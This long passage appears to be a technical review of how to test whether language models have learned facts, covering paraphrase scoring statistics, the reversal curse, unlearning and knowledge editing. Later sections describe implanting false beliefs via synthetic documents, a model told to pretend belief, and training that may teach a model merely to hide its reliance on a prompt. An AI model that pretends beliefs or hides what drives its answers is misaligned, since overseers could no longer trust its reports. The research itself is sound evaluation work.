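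The all-phrasings score has only one result per fact, so 200 facts give 200 observations however many phrasings there are. At a score of 59%, the margin is almost ±7 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the standard formula usually gives margins that are much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. If all 200 facts pass, for example, the standard formula gives a margin of zero, and so does resampling, because every resampled set also has a perfect score. The method used for five correct answers gives a more sensible result, an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of facts that would fail.

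If every fact uses the same five templates, the margin from resampling facts also leaves out variation between templates. It describes only how the score might change with other people's birthplaces. Five templates are too few to estimate the variation between templates well, but drawing a different set of phrasings for each fact from a larger pool would include some of it in the margin.

When comparing two models, the tester should look at the difference on each fact, because both models will probably find some of the same facts hard. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

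√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same facts. If each all-phrasings score has a standard error of 3.5 points and r is 0.5, the margin on the difference is ±6.9 points, compared with ±9.7 if the tester ignores the correlation. An eight-point lead would be convincing by the first calculation and not by the second. The software library *evalci* (2026) does both this paired comparison and the adjustment for related answers. With the resampling method, the tester gets the same benefit by drawing one set of facts each time and scoring both models on it.

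## What failure on some phrasings shows

Suppose a model answers "Lund" to four questions about Dalia Merrow's birthplace and "Malmö" to the fifth. Under the all-phrasings rule, it gets no credit for the fact. But the wrong answer may have a cause unrelated to what the model has learned.

### Five explanations of a mixed result

| Explanation | What to check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
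| Lucky guesses on the phrasings it got right | Ask the same questions about untaught control people | "Lund" is about as common an answer for them as for Merrow |
| Fact stored but not retrieved | Use wording close to the training text, or let the model reason before it answers | Accuracy rises for taught people but not for controls |
| Ambiguous question | Show people the training sentence and ask them the question | They disagree about the answer too |
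| Sensitivity to prompt format | Keep the question and change only the layout or punctuation | The answer changes |
| Grading error | Read the reply | The grade is wrong |

The easiest check is to read the failed reply. After that, the tester can put the training sentence in the prompt and ask the failed question again. If the model still answers "Malmö", memory can't be the main problem, because the prompt contains the fact, and the tester should suspect the question or the format. If the model now answers "Lund", the question is clear enough, and the model either lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it.

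The correct answers to the other phrasings help decide between those two, unless they were guesses. Suppose the model answers "Lund" to a fifth of the questions about people it was never taught about. If it guessed afresh each time, it would get at least two of five phrasings right 26% of the time, so two correct answers are weak evidence that it has stored Merrow's birthplace. It would get four or more right less than 1% of the time, although a model that repeats its guesses could do this much more often.

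Surface matching is an extreme case of a model storing a fact but not always being able to retrieve it. If retrieval is the problem, the model should fail more often as the phrasings get further from the training text. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be something about particular questions.

### How much the format of a prompt matters

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' scores fall after changes to a prompt that leave its correct answer the same. It tested four kinds of change: word-level errors such as typos and split words, padding such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, added text such as a persona, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows the drop in percentage points from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

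| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A few stray characters hurt most models' performance more than a new wording did. A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A tester should therefore use the same layout for every phrasing. Otherwise, a failure on one phrasing may come from a line break that the others didn't have.

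Paraphrasing has a small effect partly because of how the model is tested. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model doesn't have to produce it. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewording them in more standard English. And the averages can stay almost the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

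To capture those individual changes, they split the variation in a model's grades into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the same question getting different grades in different versions. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, and p is the average of those shares, then

brittleness = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / p(1 − p)

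The four invented people in the previous section's table had 4, 5, 0 and 2 correct answers out of 5. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.10 and p(1 − p) is 0.2475, so the brittleness is about 40%. In *Brittlebench* it was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The *Brittlebench* figures cover all four kinds of change and are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt once and some answers might have changed if they had asked the identical question again.

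### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

Calderon and colleagues designed a test, WikiProfile, to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has stored but can't recall. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used web search to discard any with more than one possible answer. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Its ten questions are:

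- Two that imitate the training text. The model reads the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears, and either continues the sentence or answers a question about the bassist.
- Two direct questions without the passage, which ask for the bassist. One is close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is conversational.
- Two reverse questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band, again in two wordings.
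- Four multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions.

A model passes a question if it meets the previous section's pass mark. It has *encoded* a fact if, without reasoning first, it passes at least one of the two questions that include the passage. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions that aren't multiple-choice. The researchers test knowledge both with and without reasoning, which gives five profiles.

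| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest of the 13 models in the study, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

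Larger models stored more facts, but their recall did not improve as much. In Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest version to 23% in the largest, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. Rare facts were also harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

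The two definitions account for some of the difference between storage and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but as knowing the fact only if it passes four out of four. If a model passed every kind of question 90% of the time, independently, it would encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66% (0.9⁴). These figures are close to those of the strongest models in the study, even though this model would be equally good at recall and completion. Real failures tend to fall on the same facts, which makes this artificial gap smaller but probably doesn't eliminate it.

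Reasoning helped far more with encoded facts than with others, which is better evidence that some facts were stored but hard to reach. But a few borderline questions would have passed on a second attempt even without reasoning. A tester who repeats the experiment can correct for this by rerunning the failed questions without reasoning and subtracting that recovery rate from the rate with reasoning.

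A model may be able to guess the answer from clues in a passage of about 100 words. The researchers chose answers that were hard to guess this way, and the smallest Gemma failed on at least 85% of the facts, which suggests that they mostly succeeded. A larger model could still be better at using the clues. Testing a model on passages about events after its training cutoff would show how often it can guess correctly without having seen the fact.

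Calderon and colleagues also compared success rates on the two wordings of each question. They ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences. This shows only that neither style was harder overall. It is consistent with the many studies in which wording matters, because failures on different facts can cancel out.

### Whether reverse questions belong in the set

Many of the failures on WikiProfile involve the direction of the question. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. For 40% to 50% of the facts that the larger models did not know, they failed only the reverse questions. If the definition of knowledge had used only the direct questions, the recall problem would have looked much smaller.

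In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the difficulty with reverse questions its name. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, which always put the name first for 30 of the facts and the description first for another 30. They then tested the model with new prompts in both orders.

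| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Exact-match grading partly explains the 50% score, because it is harsher on descriptions than on names. In the reverse order, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Training on varied text had helped the model with new wordings but not with the reverse order. Language models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the problem wasn't the logic.

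With real people the effect was weaker. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named correctly, it identified the celebrity for only 33% of them, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The order of the training text is a likely cause, since people write about Tom Cruise's mother far more often than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that also training on text with the word order reversed and the names left intact greatly improved results on reverse questions.

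Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse as a failure of recall. Their reverse questions, when given with four options, were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as easy for the other four. The researchers conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions. But an option such as "Love and Money" gives the model the band's name, so it could recall the bassist in the order it learned and answer correctly without a link from the bassist to the band. Facts on Wikipedia have also probably appeared in both orders somewhere in the training text, while Berglund and colleagues' test facts appeared in only one.

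A reverse question does not belong in a paraphrase set, because paraphrases must have the same answer. The answer to "Where was Dalia Merrow born?" is a city, but the answer to "Who was born in Lund?" is a person. Many people were born in Lund, so the reverse question also needs extra details to narrow it to one answer. Calderon and colleagues had this problem with a question about which film premiered at a certain festival, and solved it by adding the director's name. The extra detail gives the model another clue, and a person's name is harder to guess than a city, so the two directions differ in more than word order.

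A developer whose users will ask in both directions should still test both, but report a separate score for each. If a single score counts a fact as learned only when the model answers every phrasing correctly, a model that handles every wording of the direct question could still fail every fact because it misses the reversed question.

### Scoring each answer by its best wording

A model that fails on one wording may still favour the right answer in another. ParaEval, the method that Janeiro and colleagues propose for multiple-choice tests, looks for that other wording. Claude writes up to five alternative wordings of each option, which then gets this score:

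score of option i = the highest log P(wording | question) among all wordings of option i

The wrong options need rewording as well as the right one. When the researchers reworded only the correct answers on ARC-Easy, the accuracy of their smallest English model rose from 72.3% to 79.9%, simply because the correct answers had more chances to be chosen.

The opening section described a gap of about five points on ARC-Easy between the smallest English model and its counterpart trained on a Spanish translation. More than half of that gap came from the prompt rather than the wording of the answers. The gap fell from 5.3 points to 4.0 when the Spanish model received its instructions in Spanish, and to 1.8 when both models also saw five solved examples. Best-wording scoring then moved it to −0.3.

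The next table shows the English model's lead, in percentage points, for models with one billion and eight billion weights. All results use the improved prompts.

| Test | 1B, standard | 1B, best wording | 8B, standard | 8B, best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

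The researchers also compared the original English model with one trained on text translated into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, the original model's lead shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, it went from 4.4 points ahead to 1.3 points behind.

Some of the best wordings change what the question tests. The correct option in one question about identifying minerals was to drag an edge of the mineral across a tile. The model chose it only after Claude had shortened it to "Streak test". A model has to recognise the procedure to choose the original option, but the new one names a standard test for identifying minerals. The model may have known the name without knowing what the test involves.

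### Whether translation kept the knowledge the same

ParaEval's main argument depends on the matched models having the same knowledge. If they do, any gap in their scores is an error in the test, and a method that removes the gap is an improvement. Janeiro and colleagues describe the knowledge as identical, but judging by their own figures, it seems to have been only similar.

The translation lost some content. On a scale of 1 to 5, three model judges gave 500 translated documents average scores of 4.51 for meaning and 4.44 for completeness. The automatic filter removed a long document's translation only if it was less than a fifth of the original's length, so a translation that had lost three-quarters of its text could stay in the training data.

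The Spanish models may also have been trained on less of the corpus. Models of the same size were trained on the same number of tokens, but by the paper's counts, the ARC-Easy questions take 18% more tokens in Spanish than in English. If the training text expanded similarly, the smallest Spanish model was trained on fewer documents than its English counterpart before reaching its limit of 60 billion tokens.

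TriviaQA, which asks for facts without giving options, is the closest of the tests to a paraphrase test. Even with better prompts and a longer list of accepted answers, the English models led by 4.4 points at the smallest size, 6.6 at the middle size and 2.2 at the largest. The researchers attribute these gaps to correct answers missing from the list. When models judged the answers, all the gaps fell below two points, which supports this explanation, but there could still be a small difference in knowledge.

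A shrinking gap is not enough to validate the method, since a test that measured nothing would also show no gap. ParaEval also reports that the largest English model beat the smallest by 7.7 points on MMLU under both standard and best-wording scoring, so the new method still detected a difference in ability about as well as the old one.

Wording therefore probably caused most of the gap on the multiple-choice tests, but the remaining half-point could be a real difference in knowledge. A more direct check would be to add invented facts to both versions of the corpus, confirm that the translation had preserved each one, and compare the models on those facts alone.

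### Claims of presence and claims of absence

ParaEval treats success on one wording as evidence that the model has the knowledge, while WikiProfile counts a fact as known only if the model answers every question about it correctly, so the two rules suit different claims.

| Claim | Result it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds the fact robustly | Correct on every phrasing | One genuine failure |
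| The model has stored the fact in some form | Correct on at least one phrasing, more often than guessing would explain | Nothing conclusive, since an untried phrasing might work |
| The fact is absent, or training has removed it | Wrong on every phrasing | One genuine success |

If a model gives Merrow's birthplace in four phrasings out of five, the result supports only the middle claim. The four correct answers show that the model has the fact, but its knowledge isn't robust because it fails on the passport question.

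A test of robustness should also include wordings far from the training text, whereas a test of absence should make the question as easy as possible by using the trained wording and adding helpful context like WikiProfile's passages. A developer who tests whether a fact was removed by asking one awkward question makes the desired result more likely, because the model may fail that question even if it retains the fact.

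Such claims are common in unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular information, such as private data. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on 100 questions about five historical events. One question was how many seconds into its flight the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. They wrote 15 paraphrases of each question and asked each one twice, once alone and once after three solved examples on other subjects. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every answer wrong.

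Compared with asking a single question, this raised the share of facts found to remain in the model by up to 43 percentage points, depending on the method. In a second test, about famous people, a model treated with an unlearning method called GradDiff answered 0% of single questions correctly, but it could still answer at least one version of 22.1% of them. *TULIP* (2026) likewise reports that two other unlearning methods did much worse when the questions were reworded.

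With 30 answers per fact, luck and grading errors become serious problems. A grader that accepted 1% of wrong answers, independently, would count 26% of the facts the model had completely lost as remembered (1 − 0.99³⁰). Yes-or-no questions are worse, because a model that guesses afresh each time will almost certainly be right at least once. Singh and colleagues asked for names, dates and places instead. Two of their methods scored 0% on the full test, so false successes can't have been common for those methods, but one of the two had trained the model to reply "No idea", which is easy to grade. Running the same test on facts the model never learned would give a better estimate of how often false successes occur.

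*Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores the two kinds of fact in an unlearning test differently. For facts the model should have lost, it uses the most revealing answer across all paraphrases. For facts the model should have kept, it uses the average, because a paraphrase can lead the model to a different but equally valid form of the answer. The average is reasonable for checking general damage to the model, but it would not show that the model holds any particular fact robustly.

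Even failure on every direct phrasing does not prove that a fact is gone. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several linked facts often recovered information more easily than direct questions did. Singh and colleagues instead trained their models further on 200 questions about unrelated subjects. Before this training, a model treated with GradDiff could answer at least one version of 2% of the questions about the historical events. Afterwards it could do so for 51%, although the training had included none of those facts. For the method that teaches the model to say "No idea", the figure rose only from 0% to 3%.

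## What success on every phrasing leaves untested

A model can answer "Lund" to all five questions about Dalia Merrow's birthplace and still say "Norway" when a tester asks in which country she was born. All five phrasings test the same link, from Merrow to Lund, and fifty more would too, so a model that has stored only that link would pass them all.

The country question also depends on the fact that Lund is in Sweden, which the model probably learned long before it was trained on text about Merrow. But the model has to recall "Lund" without being asked for the city, and then use it to find the country.

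Stronger tests differ in how far they move from the fact itself.

| Test | Example | What it requires besides recall |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | In which country was Dalia Merrow born? | Combining the fact with another one |
| Use in another task | Plan a festival for Merrow's centenary in her home town. | Noticing that the fact matters |
| Challenge | Are you sure? Her publisher says Malmö. | Keeping the answer under pressure |
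| Internal representation | Compare the model's internal activity on "Merrow was born in Lund" with its activity on well-known truths. | Storing the statement as it stores other truths |

### Consequences of the fact

MQuAKE, one of the datasets on which Pohl and colleagues compared editors, tests the consequences of an edit with questions that need two to four linked facts. *MQuAKE* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes a test in which GPT-J was edited to reflect real changes, such as a new head of state. Every editing method except fine-tuning taught the model to recall the changed facts almost perfectly, but the edited models did much worse on the linked questions than GPT-J had before the edits.

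He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested each link separately in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. In one example, the editor ROME teaches GPT-J that the tallest building in the world is the Eiffel Tower. The model should then place the world's tallest building in France. The prompt encouraged GPT-J to answer without writing out any steps.

| Position of the edited fact | Edited fact, reworded question | Other fact | Both facts combined |
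|---|---|---|---|
| First (240 questions) | 92.5% | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| Second (359 questions) | 79.7% | 74.9% | 3.9% |

If the model's errors were independent and it had combined the two facts whenever it could recall both, it would have scored about 84% in the first row and 60% in the second. A paraphrase test would have given only the scores for the reworded questions.

He and colleagues trace part of the problem to the order of the model's layers. The model has to identify the building before it can look up the building's country, so the second fact has to be in a later layer than the first. These edits were in layer 5, often too early for a second fact. Moving them to layer 20 raised the 3.9% to 10.0%, but accuracy on the reworded question fell from 79.7% to 28.1%.

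Copying each edit into six layers raised the score for second facts to 39.8%, but it also made the new answers spread to other subjects. On CounterFact, the model still preferred the old, correct answer on 17.0% of questions about similar subjects, down from 76.3%.

RippleEdits, introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), tests whether facts that follow from an edited fact also change and whether unrelated facts stay the same. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the six criteria RippleEdits uses. The examples below are invented, and in most of them an edit has changed Merrow's birthplace from Lund to Oslo.

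| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | If the edit makes Tomas Vell her brother, she is his sister |
| Compositionality I | Her country of birth is Norway |
| Compositionality II | The author of *The Salt Ledger* was born in Oslo |
| Subject aliasing | "D. Merrow" was born in Oslo |
| Preservation | If the edit adds a novel to her works, *The Salt Ledger* is still one of them |
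| Relation specificity | Her mother is the same person as before |

RippleEdits scores these criteria only for edits that pass an initial check. In the masked-diffusion study, the scores covered between 18 and 99 edits, depending on the model, the method and the criterion. Two editors' scores may therefore be based on different facts, and an editor that passes the check only on easy facts can score higher than one that passes it on a larger number of facts.

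A model can also reach the right consequence from the wrong fact. If it has learned that Merrow was born in Malmö instead of Lund, it will still answer "Sweden" when asked for Merrow's country of birth. *PokeMQA* (2023) counts a linked question as solved only if every intermediate answer is correct, but this works only when the model writes out its steps in order. Another solution is to ask about a consequence that would be different if the model had made a likely error. For example, the founding year of the university in Merrow's birthplace would distinguish Lund from Malmö.

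A model can also guess the right country more easily than the right city, because there are fewer countries, so testers should ask it the country question about the control people it wasn't taught about, too.

The wording of a linked question matters as much as that of a direct one. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) notes that each MQuAKE case has three versions of its question, and reports separate scores for questions and cases. A tester should say whether a case needs one correct answer or three to count as correct.

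### A missing fact or weak reasoning

A model that fails the country question may have learned Merrow's birthplace but be bad at combining facts. As with a failed paraphrase, the tester can check by putting the birthplace in the prompt and asking again.

| Question | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Where was Dalia Merrow born? | The model lacks the fact or cannot recall it |
| In which country is Lund? | The model lacks the second fact |
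| Dalia Merrow was born in Lund. In which country was she born? | The model cannot combine the two, or the question is unclear |
| In which country was Dalia Merrow born? | If the other three answers are right, the model has the fact but did not use it here |

This control is limited because putting "Lund" in the prompt means the model no longer has to recall the city while working towards the country, and that recall may be the step that fails. It is therefore useful to also let the model reason in writing, so that it can state the city first and then work from what it wrote. In the MQuAKE experiments, this substantially improved the edited models' answers to linked questions, which suggests that many of the edited facts were available but hard to use without writing out the steps.

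Hou and colleagues report figures for a control of this kind, using tests at three levels. In an example from BLANK, a document states that the marine biologist Aurelius Vance was born in 1962 and became director of an institute in 2008. A single-fact question asks for his nationality. A multi-source question asks for two to four facts, such as his nationality and profession. An inference question asks how old he was when he became director.

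They trained Qwen3-4B with several methods. Self-Tuning trains the model to reproduce given text and answers. GRIN, their own method, adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to varied questions. The table shows results on BLANK, along with scores for models given the source document in the prompt.

| Model | Single fact | Multi-source | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after Self-Tuning | 54.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
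| Qwen3-4B after GRIN | 52.5% | 21.2% | 31.7% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B with the document | 76.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the document | 97.1% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

Gemini's scores show that the documents contain the answers. Qwen3-4B missed almost two-thirds of the inference questions even when given the document, so weak reasoning could explain much of its failure after training.

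Weak reasoning is only part of the explanation, though. After Self-Tuning, the model scored 71% as high on single facts as the untrained model did when given the document, but only 19% as high on inference. With GRIN, the figures were 69% on single facts and 87% on inference. A test of single facts alone would show almost no difference between the two methods.

This comparison would be more reliable if the trained models had also received the document. GRIN rewarded the model for recalling relevant facts before answering, so it may have improved the model's reasoning as well as its knowledge. The drop after Self-Tuning also depends on the test. On COUNTER, the set of deliberately false facts, the Self-Tuned model scored 35.1% on single facts and 30.5% on inference.

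The multi-source questions probably measure repeated recall more than any deeper ability. If a model recalls each fact independently 54.5% of the time, it will recall two facts together 30% of the time and four facts 9% of the time. Self-Tuning's 11.4% is between those two figures.

### Using the fact in another task

A test of use gives the model a task where the fact matters, without asking the model to state it. Jan and colleagues came close to this with their broader questions about events of 2024. For each fact, they paid people online to write three questions that required real understanding of it, then chose and refined one.

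After training on questions and answers, the five models averaged 53% on the reworded direct questions and 24% on the broader ones, compared with 16% and 12% after training on translation. The advantage of question-and-answer training shrank from 37 points to 12, so a test with only direct questions would have greatly overstated it. But the broader questions may be harder. Testing these small models with the relevant fact in the prompt would show how many of the broader questions they can answer at all.

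Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built the most thorough set of such tests in *Believe It or Not*. The tests measure belief depth, the paper's term for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They check whether the model uses the fact in related contexts, whether it keeps to the fact under scrutiny, and whether its internal activity on the fact resembles its activity on true statements.

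They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods:

- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- AlphaEdit: this editor changes the model's weights directly. Because it accepts only simple statements, the researchers split each fact and its background into single-sentence edits.
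- Synthetic document finetuning: they trained the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Each fact came with several paragraphs of background, partly because the consequences of a false fact can be unclear. For example, if the background didn't say whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of a year on Earth, a tester couldn't say which answer was correct.

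One implanted fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would use this fact, the researchers gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, answering questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and making a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one.

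Prompting and document training both led the model to use most of the facts in these tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to. In the practical tasks, the main exceptions were facts that were obviously false.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same background description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on tests of whether the fact had spread into the model's wider knowledge. A tester who asked only direct questions would have missed the difference.

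Training on invented documents does not always change behaviour in this way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of their answers to directly related questions, but not their behaviour in practical tasks. Changing a model's attitude to a broad subject may be harder than teaching it a specific temperature to use in a program.

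A test of use has two weaknesses. First, a reply often doesn't show what the model treats as true. Slocum and colleagues left such replies out, so their rates describe only the clear cases. Second, a model that wasn't trained on the implanted fact may still give replies that fit it. This often happened with events after the model's training cutoff, because the false versions were plausible. The tester therefore needs that model's score for comparison.

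A model can also use a fact too often. Models trained on the documents without the ordinary web pages sometimes brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model taught a fact about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. A test of use should include tasks for which the fact is irrelevant and count how often the model mentions it.

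### Resistance to challenge

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in several ways. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the implanted fact. They also had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

Prompted models often gave up the fact, although they had used it readily in other tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit also gave it up under pressure. Models trained on documents usually kept to the fact and sometimes tried to correct Claude. The results depended heavily on how plausible the fact was. The last column refers to a test of the models' internal activity, explained below.

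| Kind of fact | Example | Document-trained model under challenge | Stricter internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually kept it | Missed all of them |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | Usually kept it | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually kept it | Detected them |
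| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Gave up some of them | Detected them |

The model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. It could have scored perfectly on a paraphrase set made up of physics questions.

The probability the model assigned to a false answer before training predicted success fairly well, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the six facts implanted in it, and the model switched which answer it supported during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

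Telling a model to scrutinise its reasoning can help reveal whether it is only pretending to believe a fact. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It scored well on direct open questions and on multiple-choice questions, but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. Direct questions can't distinguish pretence from belief, however varied their wording, so a pretending model is a useful control for any test that claims to distinguish them.

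Changing an answer when challenged is still weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. A person who has read one sentence about Merrow's birthplace might reasonably defer to someone who says the publisher disagrees. Many chatbots also tend to agree with users. The tester should challenge the model in the same way about facts it learned in its original training, such as Dante's birthplace, and compare how often it changes its answer. Never changing an answer is no better in itself, since a model that does this will also ignore good evidence.

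In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found a similar split between use and resistance. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of replies that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

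For most kinds of fact, the new model did nearly as well on questions about consequences and rough estimates as models trained on documents about a single fact. It abandoned its answer more often than they did when a user asked whether it was sure and then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate further but made the measure less trustworthy, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. Similarly, a developer who trains a model until its all-phrasings score on a paraphrase test is high can no longer use that score as independent evidence that the model has integrated the fact.

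### Similarity of internal representation

Internal tests check for signs that a model treats a statement as true, regardless of how it answers. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier of the kind Haller and colleagues used, on the model's activity for 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They applied it to the implanted facts, and a fact passed if the probe labelled the false statement true and the original one false.

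Most facts, except the most obvious falsehoods, passed an ordinary truth probe both after prompting and after document training. But prompted models often abandoned the same kinds of fact when challenged, so the probe can't measure how firmly a model holds a fact.

The stricter test looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed the most plausible ones when they had been implanted by training on documents.

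The probe's ability to detect implanted false facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. The implanted true facts were meant to keep the probe from simply recognising invented documents, but they can't rule out every such clue.

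Sutradhar and Roger instead translated activity in the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". Their trained model produced few of these terms when it used a false fact from the prompt, much like a model trained on documents about that fact. Internal activity alone would suggest that the two models held the fact equally firmly, even though one abandoned it more easily when challenged.

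### Two views of what knowing means

Researchers disagree about these tests partly because they disagree about what it means for a model to know something. Some take knowing to be a reliable tendency to answer and act correctly across contexts. Others think it requires a stored state inside the model that causes the correct answers.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compare five definitions from philosophy. The strictest of the definitions based on consequences counts a true statement as known only if the model meets three conditions:

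1. It is confident of the statement.
2. It believes everything that follows from the statement.
3. It believes nothing that implies the statement is false.

For Merrow, the second condition covers the fact that she was born in Sweden, and the third rules out a belief that her mother was never there. A paraphrase test mainly checks the first condition. It also partly checks the second, since each paraphrase follows from the fact, but it covers only the most immediate consequences.

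Fierro and colleagues applied the definition to Llama 3 8B, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers affirmed that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the strict definition the model did not know that they are.

Many people would give the same answers, and it seems too harsh to say that none of them knows a platypus is a mammal. Another of the five definitions, closer to the dispositional view, requires only that the belief usually lead to correct predictions about relevant matters. Llama 3 passed by that standard, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true. But it is hard to decide which consequences are relevant. Merrow's country of birth surely is, but the founding year of the university in her home town may not be.

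Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Only 11% of the philosophers said that language models know things now, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. Most philosophers (60%) disagreed with the definition based on correct predictions, although the researchers suspect that its use of the word "useful" put some of them off. The most popular definition in both groups requires the believer to reach the truth by aiming at it rather than by luck. Controls for guessing address luck, but there is no agreed test for whether a model aims at the truth.

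Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, defend a version of the stored-state view. They accept that people can attribute beliefs to each other from behaviour alone. But a language model's behaviour is a much poorer guide, because it consists almost entirely of text and the model can't, for example, place a bet that it cares about winning. Researchers can inspect and change everything inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal state that marks statements as true or false. They set four requirements for calling that state belief-like.

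| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state usually marks statements correctly on subjects the model should know |
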